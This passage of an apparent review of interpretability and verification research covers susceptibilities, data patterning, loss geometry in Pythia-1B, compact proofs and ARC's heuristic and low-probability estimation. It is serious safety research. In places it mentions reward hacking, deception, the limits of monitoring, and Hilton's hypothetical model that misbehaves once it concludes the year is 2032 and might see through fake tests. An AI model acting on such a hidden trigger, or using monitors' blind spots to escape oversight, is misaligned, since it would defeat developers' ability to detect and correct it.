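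Baker and colleagues measured these values in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They then ran a principal component analysis on each layer's table of tokens and heads. The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in one layer and 99 per cent in the other, and the second for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent. But the second component identified the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated text. After "the cat … the", for example, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". The values had very little correlation with the loss on each token or with the effect of removing a head, so they weren't simply a proxy for either.

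Susceptibilities split into a sum over data modes. If α labels the patterns among contexts and β the patterns among continuations, then

χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

Here s_αβ(xy) measures how much the pair of patterns α and β accounts for y following x. It depends only on the data. The term χ_αβ is the model's response to that pair, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average zero. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their s values are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. But two tokens may also have similar susceptibilities because the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

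This split is attractive for comparing models because the s values are the same for every model measured on the same text, so any difference between two models must come from their responses. But nobody knows the true probabilities of real language, so researchers can't calculate its modes exactly and have to infer them from groups of tokens that produce similar responses.

### Looking for clusters

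In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried this on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They took 60,000 tokens with their contexts from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and computed each token's susceptibility for every attention head. They then linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities and searched the resulting network for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest.

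The search produced 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues could interpret. One contains words that start sentences, such as "Finally" and "Thus", and another contains the exponent 2 in algebra. The asterisk appears in different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks emphasis in formatted text, so the clusters depend on more than which token appears. Half of the 510 clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model from the same family. The Pythia-14M clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

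The overlap with sparse autoencoders is encouraging because the two methods work so differently, one from weight perturbations and the other from hidden states. But neither gives a list of the true patterns, so the half of the clusters that don't overlap could be discoveries, mistakes or the result of differences between the two models. A cluster also doesn't show how the network uses a pattern. The patterns here are mostly grammar, code and mathematical notation, which are much more common and easier to recognise than deception.

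### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to a change in the data, one can also ask which change in the data would produce a desired response. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weight given to each training example, dμ the resulting changes in the components' averages, and χ the whole table of susceptibilities. To first order,

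dμ = χ dh, and so dh = χ⁺ dμ.

The pseudoinverse of χ, written χ⁺, gives the smallest reweighting of the data that produces the desired change, if any reweighting can. The size of this reweighting is inversely proportional to the strength of the relevant mode of χ. A mode with strength 0.01 needs a reweighting 100 times as large as a mode with strength 1, and that may no longer count as a small change.

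They first targeted the induction circuit in the same kind of 3-million-parameter model. They scored the training tokens by the second principal component and changed how much the strongest induction tokens counted in the loss. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form in the four models they trained. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier than usual. Normally trained models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three.

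The more notable result is that susceptibilities could be used to select suitable tokens, since a researcher who already knew about induction heads might have guessed that ignoring repeated text would prevent them. Removing the induction tokens also changed the model's responses to word endings and numbers. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model.

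The second experiment is closer to a safety problem, because the models behave identically on the training data but differ elsewhere. Wang and Murfet used small transformers that decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which method it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

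In Bayesian statistics, if two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower learning coefficient eventually becomes more probable. The odds in its favour grow roughly as n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds would be about 200,000 to 1. Real training isn't Bayesian sampling, and Wang and Murfet treat the connection between the two as a hypothesis. If it holds, adding data that raise a solution's coefficient could make training less likely to reach that solution.

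To find such data, they compared susceptibilities in models that had learned each method. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end seemed hard for the nesting method. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, whose running total was below zero for much of the string, seemed hard for the counting method. They made two new training sets, each with many more strings of one kind, and trained 100 models on each set and another 100 on the original data.

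| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | higher for nesting | higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | higher for counting | lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The almost-equal strings also moved behaviour in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler rather than by making counting more complex, as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. So a correct prediction about behaviour isn't enough to confirm the explanation behind it.

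The models trained on the original data differed only in their random seed and the order of the examples, yet some learned to check nesting and others learned to count. Even the almost-equal data, designed to favour nesting, produced a mean accuracy of only about a half. A developer who had verified that one of these models checked nesting therefore couldn't assume that another did.

Wang and Murfet propose using patterning for alignment, for instance to raise the complexity of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) or to require that no component respond to deceptive patterns in the data. They describe these as possible future uses. One reason for caution is that the parenthesis experiment started with examples of both solutions, which an outside test had already distinguished. To apply the method to deception in the same way, researchers would first need models known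 to be deceptive and models known to be honest.

### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit

Murfet co-wrote all four works on data modes, susceptibilities, clusters and patterning, and most of his co-authors work at the same research organisation, Timaeus. Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide an outside test. They identified a circuit in a language model without using its loss geometry, then checked whether the geometry was consistent with it.

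They studied Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers contains eight attention heads and an MLP, a block of artificial neurons that processes each token separately, which makes 144 components. They followed these components through all 154 public checkpoints of one training run.

The task was to complete strings of nested brackets of four types. Choosing the correct closing bracket requires tracking which brackets are still open. Pythia-1B's most likely next token was the correct closing bracket at only 59.5 per cent of the positions tested, though most of its errors were opening brackets, which would usually have been legal too. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

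Researchers used interventions to identify 26 components that recognise brackets, keep track of the open ones, find which bracket needs closing and produce the answer. They also located the directions in the hidden states that store the list of open brackets. Removing these directions from the components that write them cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60 per cent. This is good evidence that the circuit uses a record of open brackets.

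Ji and colleagues found a problem with the usual way of estimating learning coefficients at this scale. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimates therefore describe the loss some distance from the trained model rather than around it. A stronger pull toward the trained weights kept the predictions intact, but the samples then reflected almost nothing except that pull. The loss was also still rising during the retained samples in 90.5 per cent of cases, so the sampler hadn't settled.

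The criticism applies most directly to estimates for large models, and it doesn't show that the experiments with 3 million parameters had the same fault. Even so, anyone reporting a learning coefficient should also report how far the samples moved and whether the predictions stayed intact.

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one component at a time, in random directions and by small, fixed amounts. They set explicit limits on how much the predictions could change, including a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. Within those limits, the loss behaved almost exactly like a parabola in every direction, so its curvature contained nearly all the information. The curvatures are the eigenvalues μᵢ of a matrix called the Fisher information. If r is the typical size of the changes, the estimate of the learning coefficient becomes

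½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ).

A direction with curvature well above 1/(τr²) adds about 1/2, and one with curvature well below it adds almost nothing. At a high inverse temperature, the formula therefore counts the constrained directions, as λ should. In Pythia-1B, however, the curvatures range from large to tiny without a gap. The count roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, without levelling off. These measurements therefore don't give a single learning coefficient, and any claim about one would have to specify τ and r.

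The paper compares three geometric quantities with each component's causal effect, meaning the change in the model's predictions when the component's output is set to zero. The Fisher trace measures the total curvature over all directions. The second quantity is the number of constrained directions at τr² = 10⁶. The gain curvature measures how sharply predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down.

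The comparison used changes from one checkpoint to the next. Ji and colleagues adjusted for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. For the last two quantities in the table, they also adjusted for the Fisher trace. The table gives the median correlation over the 144 components. The first column compares each component's geometry with its own causal effect, and the second compares it with the median effect across the whole model.

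| Quantity | With the component's own effect | With the model-wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 supports the theory less than it appears to, because the comparison value is 0.50. The Fisher trace follows a trend that most of the model shares, so it is a better indicator of when the network as a whole is changing than of which component is responsible. It still carries some information about individual components. Pairing a component's trace with the effect of a randomly chosen other component gave a correlation of only 0.26, and for 82 per cent of components the trace matched their own effect better than in a typical mismatched pair.

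The count is more specific, but it is least accurate for the components in the bracket circuit, where it would be most useful. Its correlation with changes in causal effect was 0.09 for those 26 components, compared with 0.47 for the others. This may be because a component that grows more important pushes harder along directions that the data already constrain. Similarly, in the earlier example with the weight θ, increasing s changes the effect but not λ.

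Gain curvature performs extremely well. This is less surprising than it looks, because turning a component's output down slightly is a small version of removing it, which makes the measurement close to an intervention. Still, it doesn't require choosing a replacement value, and it tracks the individual component rather than the model-wide trend.

All of these quantities can miss components that back each other up. Suppose a model's output is a + b − ab, with both weights equal to 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, so each weight seems irrelevant when measured separately, but setting both to zero reduces the output to 0. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B showed similar redundancy. Changes in their combined Fisher trace correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their individual effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight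 together, which is the effect that matters for a safety mechanism with a backup.

### Following a property through one run

A developer could use these measurements to study refusal. At every checkpoint, they would give the model the same set of harmful requests and measure each component's gain curvature at the start of the reply. A sudden change would show which components had become more or less important for those replies. The developer could then run interventions on a few components at a few checkpoints instead of testing every component at every checkpoint. The measurements can run automatically, and the Pythia-1B study covered more than 22,000 combinations of component and checkpoint.

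Such a change wouldn't show whether refusal had improved or deteriorated, since a component can become more important in either case. The change also might not come from the component itself. Ji and colleagues attributed only 21 per cent of the changes in the Fisher trace to the component's own weights. Another 35 per cent came from earlier parts of the network, and the remaining 44 per cent came mostly from later parts.

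Fisher traces are also hard to use for live monitoring, because Ji and colleagues measured changes in the weights relative to their size at the final checkpoint, which doesn't exist until training ends. When they used the current checkpoint's weights instead for seven components, the Fisher traces had a median rank correlation of only 0.60 with the original ones. Gain curvature avoids this problem because it depends on scaling the component's output.

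The choice of inputs matters even more. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between components' estimated learning coefficients and their causal effects was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. A developer who calibrated a monitor on artificial prompts might therefore misjudge the same model in ordinary use.

The main correlations appeared again on a second, independently generated set of bracket strings, but both tests used the same training run. Another run of Pythia-1B might solve the task with different heads, in which case a record of how one head developed would help little in checking the new model.

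## Proofs about a small model built from an explanation of it

Researchers have one clear example of an argument that still works after retraining. It concerns transformers that are far smaller than Pythia-1B and only pick the largest number from a short list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how one of these models does the task and turned the explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They then ran the program on 151 models trained from different random seeds. They call the result a compact proof because checking it takes far less computation than running the model on every input.

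### What the program guarantees

The verifier is a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number b. A compact proof combines a mathematical argument with a record of what the verifier returned for one particular model. The argument, which people write once, shows that b is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Together, the argument and the record prove that this model's accuracy is at least b.

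Gross and colleagues build the explanation into the verifier itself. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, supply it as a separate input E alongside the weights θ, and require that

V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of θ, for every θ and every E.

This condition, called soundness, prevents a mistaken explanation from producing a false guarantee. If the explanation doesn't fit the model, the verifier returns a low bound, perhaps 0. A bound of 0 is vacuous because it holds for every model.

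Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy, with no need to understand how the model works. Running an accurate model on half the inputs and counting the rest as failures gives a lower bound of about 50 per cent for half the work. In *40* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview, Gross treats this trade-off as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. He also points out that the length of a proof means the time needed to check it. This excludes the time researchers spend studying the model, which has to be spent again if a new model needs a new explanation.

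### A transformer that picks the largest number

The main task is to read four integers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues chose four integers because that was the longest sequence for which they could check every case and compare the result with their proofs. Each of the 151 models is a transformer with one layer, a single attention head, no MLP, and a hidden state of 32 numbers. The researchers trained each model on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the total. The models' mean accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92 per cent.

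A model this simple can be written as a few tables. One 64-by-64 table gives the attention score of every number, given the last number in the sequence. The model turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1. Another table shows how much attending to each number raises or lowers each possible answer. A third shows the last number's direct effect on the answers, which bypasses the attention head. Smaller tables show the slight effect of a number's position in the sequence.

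In the model that Gross and colleagues studied closely, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Across all 151 models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. Copying works for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers, and only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those.

### How the explanation shortens the proof

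The largest saving comes from the way attention combines tokens. Let aᵢ be the attention score of token i, and let vᵢ be the amount by which attending to it favours some wrong answer over the right one. Let d be the direct effect of the last token on the same comparison. The model prefers the wrong answer if

Σ exp(aᵢ)vᵢ / Σ exp(aᵢ) + d > 0.

Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into

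Σ exp(aᵢ)(vᵢ + d) > 0,

which has one term for each token. Now take the sequence 10, 25, 60, 33. Its sum is exactly the average of the sums for 10, 10, 60, 33 and 25, 25, 60, 33. If the model gets both of those right, both sums are negative for every wrong answer, and so is their average. The verifier therefore doesn't need to check the mixed sequence.

This simplified version ignores positions. Gross and colleagues prove a version that includes them by assuming the worst possible order of the tokens. The verifier then has to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is. This proof takes about 34 million arithmetic operations, compared with 140 trillion for checking every sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. The worst-case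 assumptions lower this guarantee by about 4.6 percentage points.

The cubic proof uses very little of the explanation. To shorten the proof further, the verifier has to avoid checking the third number individually, which requires the fact that attention grows with size. Suppose the largest number is 60 and we choose a gap of 5. The verifier treats all numbers up to 55 as one group. It assumes that a number from this group gets as much attention as any of them could, and favours a wrong answer as much as any of them could, even if those two maximums come from different numbers. If the model would still answer 60 under these assumptions, the proof covers every sequence whose other numbers come from the group. The verifier counts sequences containing 56, 57, 58 or 59 as failures.

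Adding separate worst cases can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose one quantity is k plus a small term and another is −k plus a small term, where k is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but their separate minimums are about 0 and −10, which add up to about −10. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums, so that k cancels. This raises the accuracy guaranteed by the shorter proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

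The verifier may also be able to save computation on the attention table, which is the product of four matrices. A singular value decomposition shows that one pattern in the table, the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The verifier can calculate this pattern exactly and bound the rest.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approximate) | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
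| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% (exact) |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The proofs in the last two rows save no computation at this size. They reduce the computation needed for the attention part when the vocabulary is large, but the total stays high because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the table that copies numbers to the output. The researchers suspect they couldn't find one because they don't fully understand how the model does the copying.

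They tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They also counted the numbers each proof has to calculate directly because the explanation doesn't predict them. The count is about a billion for the check of every sequence, 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter ones. The link between understanding and short proofs is plausible, but they call the correlation only suggestive.

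The method becomes more useful when there are too many inputs to check them all. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences or a larger vocabulary. For sequences of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

### Reusing a strategy on a new training run

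Gross and colleagues interpreted one model in detail and then used the same verifiers on all 151 models. The guarantees varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the cubic proof and 3.3 points for the best of the shorter proofs.

They reused the strategy, meaning the verifier and the argument that it is sound. They couldn't reuse a finished proof, because it includes the record of a calculation on one set of weights. If a developer fine-tunes the model, the old proof no longer applies. But the argument covers any weights in the same architecture, so the developer only has to run the verifier again. This would be very convenient for a safety check that has to be repeated at every checkpoint.

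The proof remains sound for a new run, but how good the bound is depends on whether that run has learned the same mechanism. The fit of the explanation mattered even among the 151 models, which all worked in much the same way. In one family of proofs, models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern got higher bounds, and this accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation.

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences between training runs. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. According to their explanation, groups of neurons together make the score of a candidate answer depend only on how it relates to the correct one. An idealised network that followed this rule would choose the correct answer by the same margin on every input, so running it on one input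 is enough to measure the margin.

The verifier builds this idealised network from the explanation. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised network scores the correct answer 5 points above the next best, and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be correct. If the difference could reduce the lead by 6 points, the verifier counts the input as a failure.

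The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. All 100 networks had a true accuracy of about 100 per cent. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, but for about half the guarantee was close to 0. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of the networks did depart from the explanation. For example, a vector that should have been the same throughout a group of neurons sometimes varied. The average guarantee was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks with no departure of the kinds they identified.

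So the same strategy gave a strong guarantee on some training runs and none on others, although every run had learned the task. A collapsed bound on a retrained model is a useful warning that the old explanation may no longer apply, but the bound could also have collapsed because the verifier's worst-case assumptions were too pessimistic.

A strong bound is better evidence for an explanation than many interventions provide. Wu and colleagues also turned an earlier explanation of the same kind of network into a verifier, but the verifier guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Previous interventions had seemed consistent with that explanation, yet when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation couldn't fit, the effects were in the same direction. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing any explanation of a mechanism, however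 researchers found it. It places work by Jaburi and colleagues (2025) in the same line of research.

### Structureless errors

Gross and colleagues identify "structureless errors" as the main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning. These errors are what an explanation leaves unexplained, and they look like random noise. The noise may have almost no effect on the model, but a proof has to rule out the possibility that it all adds up in the worst way.

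For example, suppose each matrix in a chain has a 32-by-32 remainder whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Each entry in the product of two remainders is a sum of 32 terms, and each term is 0.01 or −0.01. Most of them cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.01 × √32 = 0.057. A verifier that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for all the terms having the same sign, which gives 0.32. Multiplying by further remainders widens the gap:

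| Remainders multiplied | Typical size of an entry | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.28 |

The bound grows even though the real error shrinks. After three matrices, the bound has become too large to certify a correct answer that leads by 1 point, although the typical error is only 0.03.

The same thing happened with the four matrices behind the attention table. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the accuracy guarantee was trivial. A more careful way of bounding products recovered part of the guarantee.

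This network is small enough that the verifier could multiply the matrices and see that the errors cancel. However, Gross told Filan that with nonlinear steps in between, one has to consider all the ways those steps might interact, which takes about as much computation as running the model on every input. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise and make proofs easier. This wouldn't remove all the noise, because some of what looks like noise in one calculation comes from circuits that are useful elsewhere. Another option, which Gross and colleagues leave to future work, is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case.

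### Attempts to reach larger models

The models that pick the largest number have no MLP, while language models have one in nearly every layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. The model adds two numbers modulo 59, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Earlier studies had established what the MLP computes by running it on every input.

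Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. The error depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so a verifier can bound it by going through the neurons once, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. The bounds were non-vacuous, and the researchers found the same structure in another 150 transformers. The bounds apply to the MLP's output and don't guarantee the whole model's accuracy.

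All of these proofs needed people to work out a mechanism and write an argument for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the hidden states of many layers using one shared set of features. The same procedure could then turn any model's crosscoder into a proof. At each layer, the proof uses the rule

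error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two hidden states. If K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.13 after three and 3.64 after six.

Part of the new error arises because several features can affect the same neuron. The proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron on each input and treats the effects of the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30 per cent of the features' total effect on a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80 per cent but increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent. In the one layer examined most closely, the crosscoder trained with the penalty also preserved only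 half as much of the model's performance as the ordinary one.

The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds within individual MLP layers, but none for the full model, which has only 33 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Gross and colleagues regard scaling as an open question that depends largely on whether interpretability can produce faithful enough explanations of large models.

### What a guarantee of accuracy covers

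A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent still allows the model to fail on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million sequences. Testing 10,000 random sequences would give a much closer estimate of the true accuracy. Unlike random testing, the proof divides the inputs into cases and shows which ones the model must get right, so an attacker can't find a failure among those cases.

Using the same division into cases, the verifier could also give more weight to dangerous inputs or calculate the largest possible number of failures. Gross warns that the resulting bounds might be much worse. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Gross and colleagues leave that gap to future work.

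None of these proofs establishes a safety property. In principle, the method works for any score with a formal definition. It is easy to define "outputs the largest number" for every possible input, but not easy to define "refuses harmful requests" that way. If a developer used an automated grader as the definition, the proof would inherit the grader's mistakes.

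## Estimates used where proofs become too long

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks, because they have to assume that errors combine in the worst possible way. ARC wants to replace the worst case with a best guess, which may be wrong but has to follow from the model's structure rather than from a sample of its outputs.

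### Heuristic explanations

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of estimate a heuristic explanation. The method is to assume that a system has no structure except what someone has pointed out, and then calculate what follows. Mathematicians often reason this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but the digits show no known pattern, so mathematicians treat them as random and estimate one in ten. Unlike a correct proof, this estimate would need revising if someone found a pattern.

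ARC tried the method on the transformer that picks the largest number from a list. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, the only known explanation predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate is corrected only for the 100 tested inputs, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is badly wrong, and it stays wrong until someone finds out why the network behaves that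 way.

ARC's rule against generalising from samples is meant for models that might behave well only when they recognise a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal overview by an ARC researcher, extends the rule to the model's components. A mechanistic estimate can't assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples.

### Counting surprise

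A heuristic explanation can fail by leaving too much unexplained, or by containing so many special cases that it explains nothing. ARC measures both faults in bits, using a method called surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a coin toss carries one bit. The total is

total surprise = bits to state the explanation + bits of surprise left in the behaviour.

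ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output would seem equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the behaviour has 256 bits of surprise.

The final gate is an OR gate. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND gate. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each of the 256 results now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all of them. The positions of the NOT gates in one half of the circuit also determine their positions in the other, and wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa.

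| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and, by itself, raises the predicted chance of TRUE only from 75 to 78 per cent. Another 7 bits are enough to complete the explanation, which is that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, and either a statement or its opposite must be true. A search that kept only the steps with a large immediate benefit could therefore miss the best explanation.

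ARC's criterion for full understanding compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the model. Choosing the best of 1,024 random models takes 10 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise is no higher than the number of bits used to select the model, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In the example, ARC generated the top half at random and built the bottom half as its negation, so no further pattern remained to find. The criterion also allows for dull explanations, since the best explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts may be the list of those facts.

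### The matching sampling conjecture

Surprise accounting measures understanding, but not whether an estimate is worth the computation. Since 2025, ARC has focused on a more practical benchmark, random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation, given suitable advice about a model's structure.

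In the formal version, a model with weights θ takes a context c and a random input x, and outputs a number M(c, x). For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there should be a piece of advice π that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ. For any tolerance ε, G may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the model, and its error has to satisfy

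average over c of (G − true average over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The right-hand side is the squared error of an average over 1/ε² random inputs. With 10,000 samples, ε is 0.01. If the output is 0 or 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so the typical error is 0.005, and the estimator has to do at least as well. If there were only one average to estimate, the advice could contain the answer. The contexts prevent this because short advice can't list the answers for a huge number of them.

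The argument for the conjecture is that a large discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, which is far too big to be chance across 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The cause might be that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. The advice could then point out the resulting correlations, and the estimator could calculate their effect. Or it might be that only ten of the input bits matter, and by luck the circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice would then identify the ten bits, and the estimator would check all the combinations. In both cases, the estimator with advice should do no worse than random sampling.

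This is a reasonable intuition, but ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can prove or refute the conjecture in full generality. Researchers can still test it on particular kinds of network. Even if adequate advice always exists, finding it could take an infeasible amount of computation.

### Failures too rare to sample

An estimation method that only matched sampling would be of little use for rare failures, because a model with a failure rate of 0.03 per cent could still show no failures in 10,000 prompts. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

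*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. But the estimate depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the assumption of independence needs much stronger support than the three measurements do.

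Such tiny probabilities matter because they can rise sharply when the inputs change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then does something completely different. Testers could give it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. With a good way to estimate low probabilities, they could randomise the details they were unsure of, such as the president's name, and estimate how often the model would be convinced, without having to produce a convincing fake. If three neurons each checked a different detail, an algorithm might find that all three firing together would trigger the bad behaviour, even if nobody had found an input that made all three fire.

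An audience member at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of a catastrophe on ordinary inputs would be informative about an adversary's inputs. Hilton replied that testers would still have to come up with plausible situations, as in any adversarial training, but he wasn't sure that this fully answered the question. With this method, testers need to find only a distribution that contains a trigger, not the trigger itself, but they would still miss a trigger outside that distribution.

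Hilton also described experiments on transformers with one, two and four layers. A "catastrophe" occurred when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular word, such as "tree". The researchers picked words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They used a billion runs to find the true probabilities.

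In the one comparison on language models, the best method based on hidden states split each state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, assuming that the two varied independently. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones with little extra computation. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare event more likely, then weights them to correct for this, so an input drawn 1,000 times as often as usual counts for a thousandth as much. It used gradients to find these inputs but otherwise treated the model as a black box.

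### Success on untrained networks

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks and got its clearest result in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

For a single neuron, a formula can give the average output directly. Suppose the neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron passes on positive values but replaces negative ones with 0. Its average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a full network, the neurons in a layer are correlated and their values don't follow an exact bell curve. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of cumulants for each layer, made up of the means, variances and covariances, followed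 by higher-order numbers that measure departures from a bell curve. It calculates each layer's list from the previous layer's until it reaches the output. A longer list gives a more accurate estimate if the network is wide enough, but takes more computation.

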